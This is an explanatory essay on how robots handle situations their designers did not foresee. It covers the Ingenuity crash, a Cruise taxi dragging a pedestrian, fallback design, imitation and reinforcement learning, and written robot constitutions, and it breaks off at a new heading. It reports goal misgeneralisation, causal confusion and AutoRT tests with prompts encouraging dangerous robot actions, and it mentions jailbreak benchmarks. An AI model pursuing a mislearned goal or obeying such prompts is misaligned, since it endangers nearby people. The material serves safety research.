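NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives the most likely explanation for Ingenuity's crash. Without reliable estimates of its speed, the helicopter hit a slope while moving sideways too fast. It tipped suddenly, and the strain snapped all four rotor blades. With limited data, investigators could not rule out that fatigue or unnoticed damage from the previous flight had weakened the blades.

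LAND_NOW could hardly have prevented this, because the helicopter was already landing. To land gently, the helicopter needed to estimate its sideways speed, which it could no longer do reliably over bland ground. The fallback therefore depended on the component that had failed. Perseverance's visual odometry failed on similarly bland ground later that year, but the rover could stop safely without it.

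Ingenuity's designers had planned for up to five flights over 30 days, but it completed 72 in almost three years. Its navigation system was more than adequate for the original task, but failed after the team flew it over terrain outside the conditions its designers had assumed. A way of measuring speed that did not depend on surface features might have saved the helicopter, and the investigators recommended better navigation over featureless ground for future helicopters.

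### A fallback that made a crash worse

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. Koopman reconstructs what followed from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. Times are in seconds after the taxi hit her:

| Time | Event |
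|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi's software wrongly identifies a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian. |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops, with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over and drags her along the road. |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect and see the taxi already pulling over. |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a slow stop. |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet. |

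The taxi was trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that its software chose between pulling over and staying put based on who was involved in a collision, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor side impact because it clears the road, but the rule for choosing it relied on the software's incorrect description of the crash.

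Nobody could have intervened in the 0.05 seconds between the taxi stopping and moving again. The remote connection opened quickly by human standards, but the taxi did not wait for it. Koopman argues that a short wait for remote assistance would have been justified, and that a car should not move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone who might be underneath it.

Two simpler checks did help the car respond partly correctly to situations it had not identified. The software had lost track of the pedestrian before the impact, but it still detected something in the road ahead, treated it as a possible person, and braked, although too late to avoid her. Later, it detected that the wheels were slipping and stopped, although it did not recognize that it was dragging someone. Without this check, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet.

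Cruise estimated that this fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even a long test programme could easily have missed it. Cruise recalled 950 driving systems and updated the software so that a taxi would stay still in the same crash.

People had criticized Cruise for taxis that stalled and blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the decision to design the cars to move out of the way after stopping. A rule to always stay put would have been better for the pedestrian under the Cruise taxi but worse for the ambulance that Waymo's cars later held up.

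### Choosing among fallbacks

A fallback is itself a hand-written rule, or at least a design decision, so it can fail in situations its designers did not foresee. Each of the usual responses depends on something that may not be true:

| Response | What it assumes | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The robot stays controllable at low speed | A car enters deep water |
| Retreat or pull over | The robot can move without hurting anyone | Someone is under the car |
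| Hold still | The robot is in a safe place to wait | A car is on a railway crossing |
| Ask for help | A correct answer will arrive in time | A spacecraft is landing on Mars |
| Stop the task | Nothing depends on finishing it | A spacecraft is entering orbit |

Designers can therefore give a robot several responses and let it choose according to the situation and how sure it is that something is wrong. If a car is unsure about an alarm, it can slow down and look again, which does little harm if the alarm is false. If it is still unsure and is in a safe place, it can stop and ask for help. It should end the trip only when it can't continue safely. The order should differ for a helicopter, which can't hold its position without good navigation, and for a car on a railway crossing, which needs to get off the crossing before it asks for help.

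Marron and colleagues also suggest that the robot investigate. If a large unknown object blocks a delivery robot in a factory yard, the robot could nudge it gently to find out whether it is an empty cardboard box. It could then push the object aside, go around it or call for help. They also recommend that robots check whether an action worked, so that they don't keep repeating one that failed. Investigating needs limits too, because a robot shouldn't nudge something that might be a person.

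A robot can also prepare its fallbacks before it needs them. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that does this. During normal operation, slow AI models with broad knowledge identify places the robot could retreat to and what might go wrong. When a monitor raises an alarm, FORTRESS quickly plans a path to one of those places, avoiding areas that seem unsafe. This approach classified safe and unsafe situations more accurately than querying a slow reasoning model on the spot, and it improved safety in simulated flights and on a real quadrotor drone.

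FORTRESS reduces the need for fixed fallbacks, but it still requires foresight. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that FORTRESS accepts a new fallback if the fallback is not close to a known failure state. A fallback could pass that test and still expose the robot to a danger that neither the engineers nor the models anticipated.

Before a robot commits to an action, it should check that the safe state its fallback relies on exists and is reachable. In the braking example, the car does this at every step by confirming that it can still stop before the truck. A car can similarly wait before a railway crossing until there is room on the other side. For Ingenuity, people would have had to check before take-off whether the ground was textured enough for the helicopter to land.

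A robot's sensors may not be able to confirm that its situation is safe. The Cruise taxi's lidar had a poor view of the area close to the car, so an empty reading there was weak evidence that nobody was underneath. After a collision with something that might be a person, the software could assume that the person is still there until it or a remote assistant has located them. A car following this rule would sometimes block a lane after hitting a harmless object, such as a cardboard box.

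## Does learning prepare robots for what the rules left out?

A fallback can keep a robot safe in an unfamiliar situation, but it rarely completes the task. To complete it, the robot needs a suitable action that no engineer wrote down, which it may find through learning.

The biologist Richard Dawkins makes the general argument for this in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where genes correspond to the distant designer. Genes influence an animal mainly by controlling how its cells make proteins, which is far too slow to steer it away from a predator. Dawkins compares them to the aliens in the science fiction story *A for Andromeda*, who are too far away to control events on Earth, so they send instructions for building a computer. Genes also have to act in advance, by building a brain.

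Dawkins argues that natural selection favoured brains that learn and predict because no list of responses could cover everything an animal might meet. An animal doesn't need a rule for each food if it tends to repeat whatever led to a sweet taste and avoid whatever led to pain. A few such tendencies replace many rules and work even for foods its ancestors never ate. But Dawkins points out that they still rest on a prediction. A liking for sweetness helps only where sweet things are good to eat, and it misleads people who have saccharin or unlimited sugar.

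The comparison with robots holds for the delay and for this remaining prediction, since someone still has to choose what a robot learns from. It fails because natural selection has no foresight and works through the deaths of enormous numbers of animals, while NASA can't accept losing even one rover. It also fails because engineers can test a robot before release and send it corrections afterwards, which genes can't do for an animal.

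### Why small errors grow in imitation

In imitation learning, engineers record what a skilled person does and fit a policy to the recordings. A good driver seldom drifts towards the edge of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back. A policy that drifts slightly may therefore reach a position the recordings don't cover, and drift further.

Suppose a task takes T steps, and the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while its situation resembles the recordings. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and every later step is also a mistake. A first mistake at step t then leads to T − t + 1 mistakes in total. The probability that the first mistake happens at any given step is at most ε, so the expected number of mistakes is at most

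εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2

This grows in proportion to εT². If the robot could recover after each mistake, the expected number would be only about εT.

A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 1,000 in a 100-second task. If it errs once in 10,000 decisions, it would make 0.1 mistakes per task on average if it always recovered, but up to about 50 if it never did. Doubling the length of the task raises these figures to 0.2 and about 200.

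Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced a remedy called DAgger:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy control the robot, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what the robot should have done in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the data, retrain the policy on everything, and repeat.

The data now include the situations that the robot's own mistakes lead to. If the policy can learn the expert's answers in those situations, and no single mistake is too hard to recover from, the expected number of mistakes grows only in proportion to εT. But an imperfect policy has to control the robot during data collection. That's acceptable for a robot folding towels, but a self-driving taxi would need a simulator or a safety driver. DAgger also can't help with a mistake that ends the task, such as driving off a cliff.

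### Practice in simulation

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions, and an algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the numerical reward those actions receive. A simulator lets the robot fall over millions of times at almost no cost, which partly makes up for lacking the large numbers of organisms on which natural selection acted. Engineers vary the friction, the terrain and the robot's weight between runs so that the policy can't depend on any particular value.

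This has worked well for four-legged robots. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee and colleagues (2020) first trained a policy that had exact information about the simulated ground. They then trained a second policy to imitate it using only measurements of the robot's body and joints, which a real robot also has. With the second policy, a real robot walked through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water, none of which were in the simulator.

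In *RMA* (2021), Kumar and colleagues trained a smaller robot to estimate from its recent movements how the ground and its body were behaving, and to adjust its steps within a fraction of a second. Again, the robot had not practised on stairs or sinking ground. It completed every trial on sand, mud and tall grass, 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles, and 70% on the stairs of a hiking trail. In 2022, Miki and colleagues added sensors that map the ground ahead, and their robot finished an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people.

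Mud probably caused so little trouble because a foot slipping in it behaves much like a foot on a simulated low-friction surface. Varied practice can therefore cover causes that nobody listed, much as Perseverance's tilt limit does. But the simulator has to produce those causes' effects. Engineers understand the forces on a leg well enough to simulate them, but it is much harder to program the many ways a police officer might wave a car through a junction.

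### Robots in unfamiliar homes

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Engineers usually start from a model that already handles images and text, then train it on recorded movements. Most of this training is very large-scale imitation, so its success depends heavily on how varied the recordings are.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) measures how much additional training data helps. Xiaomi's researchers collected recordings of people working with handheld grippers in homes, shops, factories and offices. They trained models on different amounts of this material, gave each the same further training on robots, and tested them in unseen rooms with unseen objects. The models had already trained elsewhere on the four tasks, which included storing shoes and tidying a sofa. Without the gripper recordings, the robot succeeded 26% of the time. With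 2,500 hours of recordings it succeeded 53% of the time, and with 20,000 hours, 75%. The last 10,000 hours added only 6 percentage points, a much smaller gain per hour than the earlier recordings brought.

In September 2026, the robotics company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes near San Francisco. Its humanoid robots had to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels, and they succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). A model without pre-training on recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 9%. Helix 2.5 had already trained on these three tasks in other places, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The statement by Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, that the robots were working "without any new training" is therefore accurate only for the homes and the objects in them.

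To pass the living-room test, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure. If a robot handles each toy correctly 96% of the time and its errors are independent, it will put away all of 14 toys only about 56% of the time.

Other tests give partial credit, which raises their percentages. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports 82.5% on longer tasks with unfamiliar objects, compared with 47.5% for a model without the same pre-training. These scores count each completed step, even if the robot doesn't finish the task. If a task has three steps and each succeeds independently 82.5% of the time, the robot finishes the whole task in 56% of attempts.

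Sunday Robotics reported a much higher figure in July 2026. According to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026), its wheeled robot folded laundry in unfamiliar homes with over 99% success, including clothes it had not specifically trained on. The robot first learned from people who wore gloves with sensors, then practised and corrected its errors on its own. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300 attempts without a failure to show a success rate above 99% with 95% confidence. Tony Zhao, Sunday's chief executive, has complained that viewers of robot videos often can't tell how many attempts came before the successful one.

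Skills can also transfer to a different machine. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, trained its model π0.7 to fold shirts with light robot arms, then had it fold them with larger, heavier arms for which it had no folding data. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had also never folded shirts with the heavier arms, succeeded in 80.6% when controlling them remotely. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The company cautions that with so much data, it is hard to be sure which tasks are really new.

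### What small changes do

A robot can do well in a new home and still depend on details that a person would hardly notice. By 2025, leading models were succeeding about 95% of the time on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. That year, Fei and colleagues published LIBERO-Plus, which changes one thing at a time, such as the camera, lighting, background, layout or wording of the instruction. They found that modest changes could reduce success from 95% to below 30%. The camera's position and the robot's starting position mattered most.

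Changing the wording of the instructions made little difference because the models mostly did not use them. Each familiar scene had been paired with a particular task in training, so the picture alone was enough to determine a model's movements.

*GWM-VLA* (2026) also uses LIBERO-Plus and adds tests on a real robot arm, with 10 attempts per task. Its method did best on familiar instructions, even when the researchers rearranged the objects. It was less effective when an instruction combined a familiar object with a familiar container in a new way. Better spatial skills evidently don't improve a robot's grasp of instructions.

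Xiaomi's model shows the same unevenness in VLABench, a simulated benchmark. The researchers trained it on ten tasks and made 500 attempts under each condition:

| What the test changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.6% |
| Textures | 62.6% |
| Instructions | 55.8% |
| Categories of object | 53.0% |
| Need for common sense | 48.4% |

New tasks are harder still. In another simulated benchmark, RoboCasa365, the model succeeded in 80.2% of attempts at single skills, 57.1% at combinations it had trained on, and 32.1% at new combinations. The last figure was still more than double the best earlier result, so progress is quick. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that an older model from Physical Intelligence, π0.5, averaged 24% on unseen tasks, although it did some of its familiar tasks perfectly.

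A better explanation can sometimes help a robot succeed at a new task. In an early experiment at Physical Intelligence, a robot using an air fryer succeeded 5% of the time. After researchers spent about half an hour improving their explanation of the task, it succeeded 95% of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. The robot apparently already had the skill, but a person had to watch it fail and reword the explanation, which the operators of a distant robot may not have time to do.

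These results suggest that learning now prepares robots fairly well for new places and objects, but less well for new tasks and meanings. This difference matters for driverless taxis because a closed freeway lane can look much like an open one apart from a row of cones, and the car must interpret the cones correctly.

### Confident mistakes and wrong goals

When a robot learns from recordings, its preparation depends largely on what the data covers instead of what engineers put in the rules. This helps because recordings can contain useful examples that nobody would have thought to write down. But gaps in the data are harder to find than gaps in the rules. An engineer can read a list of rules and notice that none mentions floods, but nobody can watch 100,000 hours of recordings to see what is missing.

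Even with plenty of data, a policy can learn the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a policy that learns to drive from recordings in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the policy can score very well on the recordings by braking when the light is on and paying little attention to pedestrians. When the policy drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may never brake.

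A policy's own confidence may not reveal the problem. Suppose a model calculates the probability that soil is firm as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

where the score s rises with the brightness of the soil. In the training data, s runs from −3 to 3, so p runs from about 5% to 95%. If the rover then reaches unusually bright soil with a score of 10, p will be 99.995%, although the model has no experience of such soil. Real networks are far more complicated but can make the same kind of error, which is why the monitors in the previous section don't rely on a single model's confidence.

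A policy can also keep its skills in a new place but use them for the wrong purpose, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a software agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so the agent had no reason to favour the intended goal.

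As in the sweetness problem, the reward was a good guide only under the old conditions. Placing coins at random during training would help, but someone has to think of doing so. Such a failure is also hard to detect during operation because the agent moves smoothly and purposefully.

Better training does reduce these habits. Physical Intelligence's recordings always showed robots putting rubbish in the bin and dirty dishes in a tub. When researchers asked for the reverse, the company's older models struggled, while π0.7 followed the instruction far more often.

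### A learned guide with a hand-written veto

Even if engineers can't rule out such mistakes, they can limit what a learned component can do. In *MLNav*, a trained network helps rank the Mars rover's candidate paths, but the hand-written ACE check can reject any of them.

Researchers ran ACE on 12,000 height maps of simulated terrain, with the rover facing in eight directions, and trained the network on most of the results. On the maps they had held back, the network predicted ACE's result with 95.1% accuracy. About one prediction in 20 was wrong, which is far too many for the final decision on a rover's safety, but the network is still very useful for deciding which path to check next.

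The researchers then compared MLNav with the standard planner on 1,500 other simulated terrains. On difficult ground, with both planners taking the first path that passed, MLNav reduced the average number of ACE checks per planning cycle from 216 to 90. One path needs 24 checks, so the rover checked the equivalent of about four paths instead of nine. Learning made the search faster but did not improve the available paths, and the rover reached its goal in 69.3% of trials, compared with 69.0% with the standard planner.

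The saved time was still useful, because using it to consider a more varied set of paths raised success on difficult ground to 78.8%. Planning 9 metres ahead instead of 6 lowered success to 59.9%, perhaps because the rover's map and slip predictions are less reliable at that distance.

The rover failed only when it ran out of time or found no path, never by breaking a safety limit. The network also worked on reconstructions of two real drives by Perseverance, although it had trained only on simulated ground. The average number of checks fell from 284 to 43 on one drive and from 271 to 28 on the other. Both drives were fairly easy, so they are weak evidence of how well the network would rank paths on very strange ground, but the rover's safety doesn't depend on that ranking.

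It depends on ACE, and a hand-written veto protects a robot only from dangers that its writers knew how to measure. Smooth, loose sand, for example, easily passes ACE's clearance check.

### Learning which ground is slippery

*Learning to Drive on Mars* tries to fill this gap with data from about 500 sols of Perseverance's driving, which covered 45 kilometres and produced 43,000 images. The rover had photographed the ground before crossing it and measured its slip afterwards, so nobody had to label the images by hand. The researchers adapted a general-purpose vision model to predict slip from an image.

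Severe slip was rare, because people and software had steered the rover away from bad ground. A model that simply predicted the amount of slip could score well by always predicting very little. The researchers therefore trained theirs mainly to rank patches of ground from less to more slippery. It then makes a low, a middle and a high estimate for each point, called q₁₀, q₅₀ and q₉₀, and combines them into a hazard score:

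hazard = max(q₉₀ − q₁₀, q₅₀)

If the middle estimate is 10% slip but the range runs from 5% to 60%, the score is 55%. The rover thus treats ground as hazardous when the predicted slip is high or when the prediction is very uncertain.

The researchers tested the model on 35 sols kept out of training. They counted a point as unsafe if the rover had slipped unusually badly there or if a rock stuck out. Given one unsafe and one safe point, the model ranked the unsafe one as more hazardous 87.4% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the best earlier method. At the threshold they chose, 83.5% of its warnings were correct, but it missed about 30% of the unsafe points.

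Those misses would be unacceptable if the model replaced the existing checks, but it only adds to them. A high score lowers a path's ranking or rules it out, and ACE still checks the paths that remain. In MLNav, the hand-written software can reject paths that the learned component ranks highly. Here, the learned component can also rule out ground that the hand-written software would have allowed. If the model misses a patch of sand, the rover is usually no worse off than it would be without the model. A false alarm usually leads to a detour, although the detour could take the rover onto sand that the model has missed.

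The researchers also connected the model to the rover's planner on a test vehicle on Earth. The vehicle steered around boulders, even though all the driving data used to train the model came from Mars. The ground was mostly flat and the obstacles were rocks, so the test showed that the parts work together but not that the rover would avoid slippery slopes. The model also had to run on a separate computer because the vehicle's own was too weak.

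Summerland Trail would be a harder test because a model trained on earlier drives might make a confident but wrong prediction about its loose soil, as the human planners did.

### Learning from corrections

A robot that can update its own policy can adapt without waiting for a human. After slipping on one slope, it could be more cautious on the next slope that looks similar. But it would be learning from very few examples, and nobody could test the new policy before the robot used it. A rover that crossed several sand ripples safely might learn to treat ripples as safe, then reach one like Purgatory Dune. Kumar and colleagues' walking robot avoids some of this risk because it updates only an estimate of current conditions and keeps its policy fixed.

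A company with a fleet can instead collect data from the moments when people had to step in, retrain the policy centrally, test it and send it to every robot. Each intervention pairs a situation the robot's own actions led to with an action a person chose, which is the kind of data DAgger requires. Physical Intelligence quotes a partner that uses robots to pack orders and noticed higher success rates and "less fatigue for our remote intervention team" with a newer model. The effect is plausible, although a partner's report is not an independent test. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence also presented a version it had trained further by reinforcement learning on real tasks.

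Interventions cover only the problems that someone noticed, and the people who intervene can be wrong. If a company had trained its cars on the answer that a remote worker gave in Austin, the cars would have learned to pass a loading school bus.

Retraining can also damage what a policy already does well. Suppose a robot calculates its grip force, in newtons, as

force = a × weight + b × shininess

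with a = b = 5. A steel cup scores 1 on both measures, so the robot correctly grips it with 10 newtons. It then crushes a glass ornament, which has a weight close to 0 and a shininess of 1 and should get only 1 newton. If engineers retrain on the ornament alone, b falls to 1 and a stays at 5, because the ornament's weight contributes nothing. The robot now holds the ornament correctly but grips the cup with 6 newtons and drops it. Retraining on both objects gives a = 9 and b = 1, which is right for both.

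Large networks have billions of such numbers, and most of them affect many behaviours at once. Engineers therefore mix old examples into new training. Xiaomi's researchers included one part of image-and-text data for every nine parts of movement data, so that the model would keep its original abilities. Engineers can also run the old and new versions on the same recorded situations and look for anything that got worse. The comparison finds damage only in situations the tests include, and Waymo's new prediction method reached most of its fleet before anyone discovered how it behaved beside a stopped school bus.

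A large fleet can learn from rare situations much sooner than a single vehicle can. If a car meets a certain situation once in 10 million miles on average, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week will meet it about every two and a half weeks. Perseverance took more than five years to drive 45 kilometres, and no other rover is exploring the same ground ahead of it. Engineers can retrain its software on Earth and send it the update, but the driving experience for each new kind of ground has to come from Perseverance itself.

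## Can general written principles guide a robot where specific instructions run out?

Robots that learn from data still struggle with new tasks and new meanings. People often handle these by applying a general principle, such as not hurting anyone. Until recently, engineers could give a robot that principle only by defining "hurt" and "anyone" in code. Engineers can now write the principle as a sentence, because a language model can apply ordinary words to cases that nobody defined. The robot's behavior then depends on how the model interprets the sentence.

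### Asimov's circling robot

The best-known principles for robots come from fiction. In Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround" (1942), robots follow three laws. A robot may not injure a person or, through inaction, let a person come to harm. It must obey people unless that breaks the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others.

Two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool, not knowing that conditions near the pool could destroy the robot. They give the order casually, and the manufacturer has strengthened Speedy's self-protection because the robot is so expensive. Speedy backs off when the danger outweighs the order and returns when it doesn't, so it ends up circling the pool.

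Suppose the order pulls Speedy forward with a constant strength of 2, and the danger pushes it back with a strength of 100/r, where r is its distance from the pool in metres. The two balance 50 metres from the pool, where 100/r = 2. A firmer order with a strength of 4 would bring Speedy to 25 metres, still too far away to collect any selenium.

Strictly ranking obedience above self-protection would have stopped the circling, but it might have destroyed Speedy and left the men without selenium. Nobody had told Speedy that the men needed the selenium to survive. Had it known, the First Law would have overridden its self-protection. Waymo's school bus fault also combined two sensible priorities with a mistaken understanding of the situation.

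### Putting the rules in front of a model

A robot constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that engineers give to a model that proposes or screens a robot's actions. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, describe an early version at Google DeepMind. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks in four office buildings, with more than 20 robots working at once at the peak. The system chose each task as follows:

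1. The robot drives to a spot with objects, and a vision-language model describes the scene in words.
2. A language model receives this description and the constitution, and proposes tasks.
3. A language model checks the proposals against the constitution. It rejects a task or assigns it to a scripted picking program, a learned policy or a human operator.
4. The robot attempts one of the accepted tasks, chosen at random.

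The constitution began with Asimov's laws, but Ahn and colleagues removed the duty to prevent harm because their robots could do so little. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, because people were more likely to ask for something that endangered the robot than the reverse. Under this order, Speedy would have stayed away from the pool. The other rules were much more specific, requiring the robots to avoid living things, sharp objects and electrical equipment, lift nothing heavier than a book, and attempt nothing that needs two arms.

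Other protections did not depend on the language model. A robot paused if the force on its joints exceeded a threshold, and people could shut it off with an emergency button. Someone had to keep all the robots in sight unless they were behind a barricade. Staff also removed dangerous objects from the rooms beforehand.

In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, 31 were unsafe or impossible. The check in step 3 rejected 17 of them, along with 28 acceptable tasks. The 14 it missed were all meant for human operators, who rejected them.

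Ahn and colleagues then set up five scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. They varied whether the models received the constitution, and also tried a prompt that encouraged dangerous proposals, such as poking someone with a pen. The table gives the share of remaining tasks that were safe and feasible:

| Check on the proposals | Prompt encouraging danger | Prompt without rules | Prompt with constitution |
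|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 18% | 70% |
| Check without constitution | 26% | 15% | 67% |
| Check with constitution | 87% | 57% | 83% |

The constitution's rules clearly helped, while a second check without them had no effect. But even with the rules applied at both stages, 5 of the 30 tasks that passed were unsuitable. The fleet's long record adds less evidence than its size suggests, because about 95% of the attempts used the scripted program, which only picks up objects.

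### Constitutions written by a model

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, tested written rules on a much larger scale. Their ASIMOV benchmark contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. They used AI models to turn images of real scenes and hospital injury reports into situations in which a robot could do something undesirable. They also had a model draft constitutions from real-world data and amend the rules to make them more nuanced.

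They compared 339 constitutions by how often a model's judgements about what a robot should do matched people's. In the normal mode, the model agreed with people 83.6% of the time with no constitution, 85.1% with Asimov's laws and 87.7% with the best generated constitution. The paper's headline figure of 84.3% also includes results from an adversarial mode. The best constitution cut disagreements by about a quarter, from 16.4% to 12.3%. Some of that gain may be luck, because the top scorer among hundreds of candidates tends to look slightly better than it is.

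Most of the good judgement evidently came from the model, not the constitution. The constitution had a much larger effect in AutoRT, perhaps because the older model there had to invent tasks in scenes full of hazards. AutoRT's rules also contained facts that no model could guess, such as that the robot had only one arm. A constitution probably helps most when it supplies such facts rather than repeating common sense the model already has.

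### Can models follow the limits of a particular robot?

Newer tests check whether models can apply such facts to what they see. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) gave models an image and a written limit. One robot, for example, could lift up to 10 kilograms with each arm, had to use both arms for 10 to 20 kilograms, and could not lift anything heavier. The models had to point to objects the robot could handle. They broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

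One failure shows that a small mistake may lead a model to break a rule it understands. The robot was not allowed to touch anything hot from friction, and the image showed a climbing rope with a glowing, smoking section. The model correctly identified that section as the part to avoid, but then pointed to it as its answer. It had looked for a part the rule prohibited touching, although the instruction was to point to one the rule allowed.

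Jindal and colleagues reduced such errors by training a model on 200 examples in which it listed every object, marked each as allowed or forbidden, and only then answered. The trained model broke the limits less often than any of the major models they tested, and its reasoning was half as long. Those models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

By July 2026, Google DeepMind was using a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, to direct the vision-language-action models that move a robot. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the reasoning model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. They don't give a failure rate, so the test shows that the model can do this but not how reliably. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced another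 benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the reasoning model rejects unsafe commands, recognizes impossible tasks and asks a person when it is uncertain. EconoTimes, in *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, reports that Google DeepMind added a benchmark in November for resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its rules.

Another approach is to turn safety judgements into small programs. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, lists several systems that check a robot's proposed actions. One of them, RoboSafe, generates checks based partly on what the robot has just done, and blocks the action or requests a new plan if it finds a danger. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes two demonstrations on a small robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. The system stopped the arm from swinging a knife around and from dropping a wooden cube onto a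 platform where a person was lying. In both cases, the arm had already picked up the object. A ban on knives would have acted sooner, but it would also have stopped the arm from putting a knife away. Two demonstrations can't show how often RoboSafe would miss a danger or block something harmless.

### Specific rules, principles and reasons

Designers can word the same concern in different ways. The table compares three instructions for a household robot, with guesses about how a capable model would apply them:

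| Situation | "Do not touch knives" | "Do not injure anyone" | "Do not handle anything that could cut someone, because your grip can slip" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knife on a table | Leaves it | May pick it up carefully | Leaves it |
| Broken glass on the floor | May pick it up | Unclear | Leaves it |
| Plastic toy knife | May leave it | Picks it up | Picks it up |
| Kitchen knife beside a toddler | Leaves it | Unclear | Unclear |

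The specific rule is the easiest to check, but it doesn't cover the glass. The general principle applies to every row but shows what to do in few of them. Adding the reason helps with the glass and the toy, because the model can check whether the reason applies. It doesn't show what to do in the last row, where either moving the knife or leaving it could end in a cut. Calling an adult would be sensible, but none of the three instructions includes that option.

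Explaining the reason for a rule can also weaken it. A model might conclude that its grip is good enough today, or accept that argument from a user who wants the knife. The specific rule leaves less room for such exceptions. AutoRT's experiments compared rules with no rules, so they don't show whether adding reasons makes a robot safer overall.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which governs a language model rather than a robot, gives reasons for its principles. According to Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the document replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act as it describes, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, whereas AutoRT's rules were only part of a prompt. The company acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the text.

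There is also a case for keeping such texts short. L. Rafael Reif, a former president of MIT, argues in *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that AI in general needs a few simple rules that everyone can understand. A short list would let people who live or work around robots know what to expect and notice when a robot breaks a rule, though it would also leave more for the model to fill in.

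### Why a sentence is hard to verify

Engineers can prove that a car obeying a braking limit will stop in time, provided their assumptions about its brakes and sensors hold. They have no comparable proof for a model told "do not injure anyone", so they have to test it on examples. In one of Jindal and colleagues' tests, leading models read 319 short scenarios based on real injuries and identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time. Even a model that made no errors in the 319 scenarios could, by the rule of three, have an error rate of up to about 0.9%. At that rate, a robot making 1,000 such judgements a day could get about nine wrong.

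A constitution's meaning can also change while its text stays the same. If a company replaces the model that interprets it, the new model may treat a butter knife as sharp when the old one didn't. The company would need to repeat its tests, much as a driverless car needs new evidence after a software update.

*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but insufficient because it tests the model's behaviour without certifying the complete system or establishing what a particular robot may do at a particular site. For example, a model may correctly command a robot to stop, but the robot's arm may take too long to come to rest.

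### Principles applied to the wrong scene

A written principle doesn't help, however it is worded, if the robot misperceives what is in front of it. AutoRT's language model received only a description of the scene, so if the description left out a knife under a napkin, the model could not apply the rule about sharp objects. Ahn and colleagues warn that motion blur or a falsely detected object can cause errors in every later step. Similarly, a principle about protecting children would not have helped the Waymo car in Austin after a remote worker told it that the school bus had no active signals.

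In Jindal and colleagues' tests, models also recognized danger less accurately in video than in text. Accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5, with a smaller drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's estimate of the last moment to prevent an injury was off by 0.75 seconds on average. That error could be acceptable when a box is slowly sliding off a shelf, but it is large when a child is reaching for a hot pan.

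If the model runs in a data centre, a robot that loses its connection cannot use it to interpret the principles. Smaller models can run on the robot, but they generally did worse than large ones in the 2025 tests.

### Keeping some limits fixed

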